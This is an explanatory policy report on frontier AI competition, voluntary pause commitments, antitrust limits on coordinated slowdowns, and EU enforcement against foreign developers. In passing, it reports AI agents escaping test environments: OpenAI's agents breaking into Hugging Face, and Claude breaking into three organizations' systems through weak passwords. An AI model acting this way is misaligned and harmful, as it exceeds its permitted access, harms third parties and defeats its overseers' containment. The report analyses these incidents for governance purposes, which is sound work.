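Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards. One requires clear evidence that Anthropic is alone at the frontier, which it will rarely have when several developers are nearby. The other doesn't apply if even one close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic would then "strongly consider" pausing, but wouldn't have to.

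### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that version on February 24, 2026. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

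Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the situation it feared had arisen. It acknowledges that no rival has yet forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind. Withdrawing the promise now was more honest than breaking it later, as thezvi concedes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But thezvi also objects that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with its own judgment of whether the benefits exceed the risks. A commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that drops it because of competition has given up much of its value.

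In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organizers also cited the dropped commitment. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

### When small additions add up

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds to the danger from what is already available. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, a second model that explains it equally well may add almost no danger. Withholding the second model would then mostly inconvenience honest users.

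This reasoning can fail when several developers use it in turn. Suppose attackers always use the model that is easiest to misuse, and the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one tenth of the share of dangerous requests that this model answers. At first every model blocks 90% of such requests, so the chance is 0.1 × 10% = 1%. Each developer considers an increase of less than half a percentage point acceptable:

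| Release | Dangerous requests blocked | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 90% | 1.0% | |
| Developer A | 86% | 1.4% | 0.4 points |
| Developer B | 82% | 1.8% | 0.4 points |
| Developer C | 78% | 2.2% | 0.4 points |

Each release passes the test, but together they more than double the danger.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would stop this decline if every developer followed it. B and C would have to block more than 86% of dangerous requests, so the chance would stay at 1.4%. They could still lower their own blocking rates from 90% to just above 86%, and nothing would bring A back to 90%.

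Developers could also measure every release against the same starting point. Compared with the original 1%, B's release adds 0.8 points and would fail. OpenAI and Anthropic already use fixed dates when they define some dangerous abilities. OpenAI judges a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, and one of Anthropic's thresholds for new weapons refers to the best AI models of 2023. Their rules on responding to rivals have no fixed date. Anthropic does promise to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

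### What one careful developer can achieve

Gan also estimates what happens if only one of the three racing developers slows down. As before, all three start with half their computing on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe starts at 75%. One developer then commits to a lower share, and the other two choose their best response.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Catastrophe probability if one holds back | Catastrophe probability if all three do | Share of the common rule's benefit |
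|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

One developer acting alone achieves a little over a quarter of what a common rule would. This is mainly because two thirds of the danger comes from the other two. The cumulative hazard starts at 1.39. If one developer cut its share of research to 0.06% and its rivals changed nothing, the total would be

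2/3 × 1.39 + 0.02 ≈ 0.94,

or a catastrophe probability of about 61%. The rivals' own slowdown accounts for the remaining drop to 57%.

The restrained developer would take 69 months to get through the takeoff period, while its rivals would take about 20. By Gan's formula for who wins commercial leadership, its chance of winning would fall from one in three to about 1%. That supports Anthropic's fear that a long pause would mostly change who leads. Still, the 18-point fall in risk would be a large benefit if the model's assumptions were right.

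When one developer slows down slightly, its rivals won't always do the same. In Gan's model with *N* developers, the others slow down only if the prize for leadership is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what a developer is worth without it. With two developers, any prize is enough. With three, the prize must be more than three times as large as that worth, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is too small, rivals speed up when they can. A small slowdown is therefore more likely to make rivals speed up when there are more of them.

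Most of the frameworks' promises concern safeguards rather than speed, and these can also help. If all three developers raised the share of their computing devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, Gan's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, even though they would also race faster. But Gan assumes that all three make the increase, and a voluntary framework binds only the company that wrote it.

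### Restraint that companies have tried

Moonshot gave up some of a model's ability without slowing its development. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, so it failed twice as often. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the new one still kept about five sixths of the improvement.

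The measure doesn't seem to have set Moonshot back much, since Kimi was still the best open-weight model in early December. It was also only partly effective. A model that scores 81% is still a capable hacking tool, and because anyone can download the weights, attackers could try to train the missing skills back in. But attackers who want a model that no developer can monitor will look at the best open-weight ones, so even partial restraint by Moonshot may be worth more than the same step by a developer that controls access to its model.

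OpenAI has given up computing power and time for safety. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it introduced monitoring that checks every token a model produces and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The monitoring requires about 20% more computing. On the same chips, a training run that would otherwise take 100 days would take about 120, so a rival that skipped the monitoring could finish almost three weeks earlier.

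OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework after finding that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. In September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level and required stronger safeguards. That month it also paused training and testing of its most powerful models to work on safety, despite the competitive disadvantage, according to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

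On November 30, twelve days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was insufficient, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In an essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

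Gan's model suggests that arriving six weeks late would lower one developer's chance of winning the prize only slightly, from 33% to about 31%. If the delay worked like slower research in the model, it would also lower the probability of catastrophe, but by only about one percentage point. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

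### Can a leader raise the standard?

Amodei believes a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates.

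Developers may well copy each other's tests and filters but refuse to copy a pause. Their frameworks offer some support for the idea that they copy each other's precautions. OpenAI notes that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, though reports are fairly easy to copy. Anthropic's rule for learning from competitors calls for a significant effort to match a better precaution only if Anthropic could do so at comparable or lower cost, and even then it doesn't require a delay.

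Thezvi objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. A company could also set an example from second place. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence than it fears by falling a few months behind, and the case for short pauses is stronger than its policy implies. But a pause of several years might leave the company without frontier models to study or enough customers to pay for the research.

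Many people inside the industry doubt that voluntary restraint can go much further. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development, and that those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that no developer could realistically slow down alone. A developer could instead promise to hold back as long as its rivals do. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors comes close to this, but the company admits that it often won't know enough about their precautions to tell whether the promise applies.

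## May rival developers agree to slow down or share safety information?

US antitrust law probably allows rival developers to warn each other about threats and compare methods for testing models. An agreement to slow down is much riskier, because courts usually condemn rivals who jointly limit what they produce, even if they mean well. This is a problem for any developer that would slow down only if its rivals promised to do the same. A law that slowed every developer would solve it, but Congress hasn't passed one. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

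### How US courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the oldest federal antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it in steps:

1. They ask whether the companies agreed at all. A developer that slows down on its own hasn't broken Section 1, even if its rivals notice and slow down too.
2. If there was an agreement, they ask whether to condemn it outright, or *per se*. They usually do so when rivals fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and the companies can't save such an agreement by giving good reasons for it.
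3. They weigh other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The challenger has to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. The challenger can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have worked as well.

Courts decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). But *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output and condemn it outright, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

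Courts make some exceptions. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), colleges had agreed to limit how many of their football games appeared on television. The Supreme Court weighed the limits instead of condemning them outright, because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules. It still struck the limits down. The exception doesn't help AI developers much, since they can sell models without agreeing on anything.

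Even under the rule of reason, safety is a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from competing on price. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous in their profession.

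Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the danger is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought a model. But a bridge collapse can also kill people who never hired an engineer, so the main difference is the scale of the harm. A developer's lawyers could argue that scale matters, but they would be asking a court to go beyond the 1978 decision.

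Developers that agreed to a pause could also face more than one lawsuit. The Justice Department and the FTC can both sue, and the department can also bring criminal charges. State attorneys general and private customers can sue even if federal officials approve of the pause, and customers can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a six-month pause had cost business customers $2 billion, the developers could owe $6 billion. A developer might therefore refuse to join a pause even if it had a good chance of winning in court.

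### Four versions of a coordinated pause

*Coordinated pausing* (Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed plan for a joint pause. Under this plan, each developer tests its models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and holds back related research. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models. Everyone resumes only after researchers have studied the danger and the precautions meet an agreed standard.

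The plan comes in four versions, and Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on what the developers promise and to whom:

| Version | What each developer promises | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing, though it may face public pressure to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | It promises the auditor to pause if its own model or a rival's fails | Moderate to high |
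| Formal agreement | It promises its rivals, in a contract, to pause | High; a court could condemn it outright |
| Legal requirement | Nothing, because the law makes it pause | None for the pause itself |

Suppose developers A, B and C each sign a contract with the same auditor, but not with each other. A's model turns out to be able to design a dangerous virus. The auditor tells B and C, and they stop work on their own similar models, even though those models have passed every test. A court could treat these as three separate contracts that happen to involve the same auditor, or as a single arrangement in which A's failure keeps B's and C's products off the market.

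Felstead thinks the developers would have a better argument for the rule of reason if the auditor were independent and its tests left no room for discretion. They could reduce the risk further if each promised to pause only when its own models failed. That would still stop the models known to be dangerous, but B and C could overtake A while it paused, which is why developers are reluctant to pause.

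OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without an agreement, but the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the charter says that the companies would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. Felstead concludes that such an agreement could violate Section 1, depending on its terms.

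### Why a credible pause is also good evidence

Each developer in a joint pause has a reason to cheat. In Gan's race model, a developer that gets a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins commercial leadership 55% of the time, instead of a third. If developers can't tell whether a rival is secretly training a new model, they may not trust the pause enough to join it.

They can make it more credible in four ways, but each gives a prosecutor something to use:

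- **Commitment.** A written promise to stop gives everyone some assurance, and is also a contract between competitors.
- **Notification.** Messages about failed tests tell rivals when to pause. They also show that the companies coordinated their decisions.
- **Verification.** Inspectors can check computing records for hidden training runs. Price-fixing cartels also monitor their members, because each member can gain by secretly selling more.
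- **Penalties.** A fine for resuming early discourages cheating, but it also punishes a company for competing.

A vague understanding would leave less evidence but would be easier to break. Anthropic has written that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Felstead points out that those details would also establish the terms of the agreement.

Outside checks can't replace cooperation by developers. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares limits on AI progress with Cold War limits on missiles, which satellites could count. A data center training a new model, however, looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore need access to developers' internal systems, which the companies would have to arrange themselves unless a government required it.

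### Sharing warnings, tests and release plans

Developers can share much useful safety information without agreeing to slow down. The best precedent is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Justice Department and the FTC. According to Mondaq, it covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The agencies thought properly designed exchanges of such information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it differs from information about prices, output, customers, costs or business plans.

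A developer could similarly tell its rivals about a prompt that gets around safeguards, or explain how its agents escaped from a test environment. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers needed to know whether their own test environments had the same flaw, but not when OpenAI would release its next model. If a warning added that the repairs would delay a launch by three months, competitors would learn that they could postpone their own launches without losing ground.

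Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already have a way to share safety information. They belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead found few public details about how the agreement works, so outsiders can't easily judge how useful it is or whether the companies keep commercial plans out of what they share.

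Sharing test methods also seems fairly safe. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, which limited what they could learn about dangers before release. But testing unreleased models would show each company what its rival was about to sell. An outside evaluator could avoid this by testing both companies' unreleased models, giving each company only its own results, and publishing any new test methods.

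The legal risk grows when developers agree on what to do with safety test results. Suppose three companies design a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons. If each company decides for itself whether its score is good enough, they have agreed only on how to measure the danger, whereas a joint promise not to release any model that scores below 90 is an agreement about which products to keep off the market. A common standard can also exclude smaller companies, for example if only the largest developers can afford the test.

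US law gives some protection to joint research and standard-setting. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that such laws only partly protect an agreement on the pace of development. A joint laboratory for safety research fits the Act much better than a promise to stop other research.

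Each company can still choose its own pace. Mondaq's article treats discussions of release dates, training budgets and the speed of innovation as legally riskier, because they affect what companies produce and when. Two developers that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models might well be fixing prices, even if they spent all the extra revenue on safety research.

### The 2026 dispute over a waiver

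Pressure for a joint slowdown grew during the summer. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. On July 28, employees of several leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and more than 1,200 people signed it within a day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

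The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down, but it didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Competitors can lawfully ask the government for this together. In *Noerr*, a 1961 case about railroads, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't stop companies from jointly asking for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors.

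On September 12, Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that AI has begun to speed up its own development faster than researchers can make it safe. The essay doesn't call for a halt. It proposes that developers take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, in three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
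2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers have far more to study in today's models than they did in those of 2023. In his essay, he acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), he asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

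Officials were less enthusiastic. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on September 15 that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He said the companies seemed to be asking for barriers against new competitors, which "sure sounds like moat digging," according to NDTV Profit. His predecessor, Lina Khan, had written a day earlier that AI is not exempt from existing laws, which she considered sufficient to deal with dangerous products.

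Two Justice Department antitrust chiefs also saw no need for an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, the former chief, said companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the current chief, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a possible model.

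OpenAI agreed that it didn't need a waiver to work with its rivals on safety. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on September 15 that the company had been talking with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and compared this with airlines helping each other avoid accidents.

Much of this disagreement arises because people mean different kinds of cooperation. Lehane and Kanter are probably right that companies can exchange safety warnings under existing law. Amodei wanted companies to be able to discuss limiting how fast they develop AI, and neither the airline comparison nor the 2014 statement shows that the law allows this. Airlines share reports of faulty parts, but they would be in serious legal trouble if they agreed to fly fewer planes.

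A bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would give AI companies a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. The exemption would mostly protect exchanges that are already fairly safe legally, but it could still help a company whose lawyers fear private lawsuits. It wouldn't cover an agreement on the pace of development.

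By mid-September lawmakers had added the Banks–Schiff bill to the annual defense bill, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by NDTV Profit. This improved its chances, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. But negotiators often drop such additions before the final vote, and the same report rated the chances of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

### Would an exemption create a cartel?

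A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to compete less. AI developers could profit from a joint slowdown even if AI posed no danger. Suppose three developers each earn $30 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each spends $20 billion of that on research to keep up with the other two, leaving $10 billion in profit. If they all cut research in half, none falls behind the others and each one's profit rises to $20 billion, but customers wait longer for better models. A developer that cut its research alone would save the same amount but might lose its customers.

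So a developer's willingness to join a slowdown is weak evidence that it is worried about safety. The agreement could remove the profit motive by requiring the companies to put the $10 billion they save into safety research, which would leave their profits unchanged. A court or regulator could check that spending more easily than it could judge the companies' motives.

Some critics see the whole plan as an attempt to protect the leaders. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls it a cartel of companies that are currently the largest and happen to be American. It argues that outside evaluators are a cost for Anthropic but become an advantage once the government makes its competitors accept them too. The article also objects to Amodei's prediction that a group of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, because his essay doesn't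 explain how he arrived at it.

Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026). PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies worry an exemption would strengthen the largest ones.

An exemption alone would create a weak cartel, because it would let the leaders slow down without stopping anyone else. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in early December, so a six-month pause could let its developer catch up. The leaders would be much better protected if the government also made it harder for followers to enter the market. Ferguson criticized this combination of regulation and an exemption, which is more worrying than either alone.

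A slowdown could both raise profits and prevent a catastrophe, so the critics' argument doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Under a common limit on research, developers would use more of their computing to serve customers and less to build better models. This might make today's models cheaper, but Gan's model doesn't include prices, so it doesn't settle how customers would fare, and Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

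Felstead wants a narrow mechanism rather than a general exemption or the status quo, with conditions that keep it from covering ordinary collusion. At a minimum, those conditions should keep prices and customers out of the discussions, let an independent body decide when a pause starts and ends, and give the exemption an expiry date. This would make it harder for the companies to turn a temporary safety measure into a permanent agreement not to compete.

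### A legal duty instead of an agreement

If a statute required developers to stop when a model passed a danger threshold, they wouldn't need an agreement with each other to do so. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. The statute would also bind developers that would refuse to join a voluntary pause.

The legal options differ mainly in who could still sue and who would have to slow down:

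| Option | Would it protect developers from federal enforcers? | From states and private customers? | Would it bind developers that refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | In practice, while the policy lasts | No, though it may persuade a court | No |
| Justice Department letter on a specific plan | In practice, for that plan | No, though it may persuade a court | No |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, within its limits | Only if Congress includes them | No |
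| Duty passed by Congress | Yes, for what it requires | Yes, for what it requires | Yes |

Guidance would be the quickest to issue. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into new ones. Several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. But an agency can only explain how it will enforce the law, not create an exemption that Congress hasn't passed.

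According to The American Conservative, Amodei also considers regulating every US frontier developer the most effective way to slow down, because regulation would cover those that won't cooperate. His follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), lists five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully self-improving AI, and pacing of the frontier.

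Even a short legal limit could make a difference. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. Without that cap, the best common rule lowers it to 6% but adds more than four years. Like Gan's other figures, these rest on assumed inputs.

A statute would solve the antitrust problem but leave the harder question of when developers should have to stop. A threshold that is too low would delay useful models for little benefit, and one that is too high would take effect too late. Large developers would also lobby over the details, so the law could still favor them. But legislators would debate it in public, smaller companies could object, and the leading developers wouldn't need permission to negotiate in private.

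### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, two weeks after Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

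The one-page text asks each company to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep models from hacking into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
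4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and it sets no penalties. The text only raises the possibility of lawmakers later making the four layers mandatory. It doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and it doesn't require companies to publish the results. Outsiders may therefore struggle to tell which company has the better controls.

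The signers also promised to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. Gan notes that the law firm Crowell & Moring thinks these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The four layers seem fairly safe under antitrust law, because none of them limits what a company may build or sell. The companies would take a greater risk if they discussed at the meetings when to release their next models. They could reduce that risk by having lawyers set a narrow agenda and letting other developers help write the standards.

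Gan finds that the accord wouldn't slow the race, because it lets each developer choose how much computing to use for making models more capable. A developer that arrives a month earlier still gets the same commercial advantage. So in Gan's model, all three developers keep using half their computing for capability research.

The accord could still lower the danger by improving safety work, but developers would use some of the improvement to go faster. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers in the model respond by raising the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66% and about a quarter of the gain is lost.

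Increasing safety research has a similar limit. In Gan's model, even if every developer devoted a quarter of its computing to safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 54% if they kept racing, compared with 4% under a common rule on speed. The model doesn't include the audits themselves, so it doesn't show how many faults the audits would catch. The accord might also help prepare for a later speed limit, because auditors who already had access to a company's systems could help check its compliance.

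### Two rivals and the cryptography findings

In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI together told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects messages and payments. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that the companies had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. It did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser also favored careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries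 will stay inside one country or a few companies.

Restricting access to the findings resembles the cybersecurity cooperation the agencies approved of in 2014. The new safeguards carry slightly more antitrust risk, because they limit what the companies' products will do. If each company chose its safeguards separately, Section 1 wouldn't apply. If they agreed on them, a court would probably weigh the lost uses against the benefits, and a narrow block on new attacks would be much easier to defend than a delay of whole models.

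Each company could have decided on its own to accept the NSA's request to pause cryptography research. A joint pause would have been riskier, because an informal request from an agency might not have protected companies that made their pauses depend on each other. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise gasoline prices. The Supreme Court answered that even tacit approval by officials would not have made the scheme legal, because only Congress could grant antitrust immunity.

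## How far do one country's rules reach when the developers are in several countries?

A country can make foreign developers follow its rules if they want to sell there, or if they need something it controls, such as chips. Neither method works well once a developer has published its model's weights, because people with copies no longer need the developer. The European Union may soon test the first method on OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States has much less power over Chinese open-weight models, and many American companies already run their own copies of them. Fear of losing the lead to China is a weak argument against audits and short delays, but a stronger one against a long pause by the United States alone.

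### Three ways to reach a foreign developer

Suppose a developer abroad is about to release a model that could help people break into power grids. A government that wants to prevent this can set conditions for selling in its market. If the developer earns $2 billion a year there and meeting the conditions costs $200 million, it will probably comply. If it earns only $100 million, it may leave the market, so small countries have less power than large ones.

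A government can also withhold something the developer needs. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law can't reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain because they are under foreign or state control, so governments have to use export controls and industrial policy instead. But a country that loses access to an input can build its own supply. Akimitsu finds that mineral reserves are much less concentrated than refining, so new refineries could break some of today's monopolies.

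Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite US chip controls. The United States has loosened those controls several times, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Chip controls also do little to limit the improvements that come from using models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robots generate data that developers can use to improve the next models.

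The third way is an agreement with the developer's own government, which can order the developer not to release the model. That government has to share the concern or get something in return, and the country seeking the agreement needs a way to check that it is being kept.

All three work best before release, because copies of an open-weight model stay online even if its developer withdraws it, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* points out. A government can still punish people on its own territory for what they do with a copy if it can find them.

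### What the EU can do to a foreign developer

According to the European Commission, the EU's rules cover any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. A Chinese developer that offers free weights to Europeans can therefore have the same duties as an American one that sells subscriptions. For the riskiest models, these duties include assessing and reducing risks, documenting safety tests and reporting serious incidents.

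OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how developers can comply. The code's safety chapter lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and signatories agree to tell the Commission how they use a model to develop or evaluate other models.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now proceed in these steps:

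1. It asks a developer for information. By early September it had sent requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to MLex (2026).
2. It evaluates the model.
3. Its AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the developer about possible remedies.
4. It asks the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

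A developer with €40 billion in revenue could owe a fine of €1.2 billion. One with €100 million could owe €15 million, or 15% of its revenue. But the Commission might struggle to collect anything from a foreign developer that has no office, bank account or paying customers in Europe.

Lawyers disagree about how strong these powers are. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and the Act also lets it fine a developer that refuses. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who advises the Irish government on AI, told MLex that the AI Office can't restrict models from the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. He is right that the Commission can only make a request, but the threat of a fine should work on a company with many European customers.

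The first big test is likely to involve the summer's escapes from test environments. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. Irregular, a testing partner, had misconfigured a supposedly simulated environment, which gave Claude real internet access, and Claude broke into three organizations' systems. It mostly used simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

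The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on November 24. It wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European organizations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though it might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Formal proceedings could cause trouble with President Trump, who accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

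### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. This exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act doesn't address cases where a model leaves a closed test by itself. OpenAI's agents were running on unreleased models, so the company could argue that the Act didn't apply.

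A Commission official says in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission won't apply the EU's rules to a model during testing, but will if the model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face is an American company, so the Commission would presumably have to show some effect on the company's European users or business.

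The Commission also told MLex that internal use might itself count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, sets out the argument for this reading:

1. The rules on general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the market, which usually means offering it to others.
2. A developer that wants its own staff to do serious work with a model normally builds it into a larger system, with tools and access to company data.
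3. The Act's preamble says that if a developer builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as being on the market.
4. Putting a system into service can include using it oneself, so internal use could bring an unreleased model under the Act.

The same preamble also supports the other side, because it exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo considers the question open.

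The argument seems stronger for a model that writes code for the developer's next product than for one that is only taking a hacking test. Because the Act covers systems whose output is used in the EU, it might even apply to work done outside Europe, such as research that an American developer's internal model produced in California and the company's staff in Paris used.

The answer matters because developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. Pistillo also cites a METR estimate from early 2026 that companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average.

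If the Act applies only after an escape, the Commission can punish a developer for poor containment but can't require better containment beforehand. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, says it would need updating if the exemption is that broad. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. It could then examine what the companies did before the escapes, though they would probably challenge this in court.

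### Chinese models inside American companies

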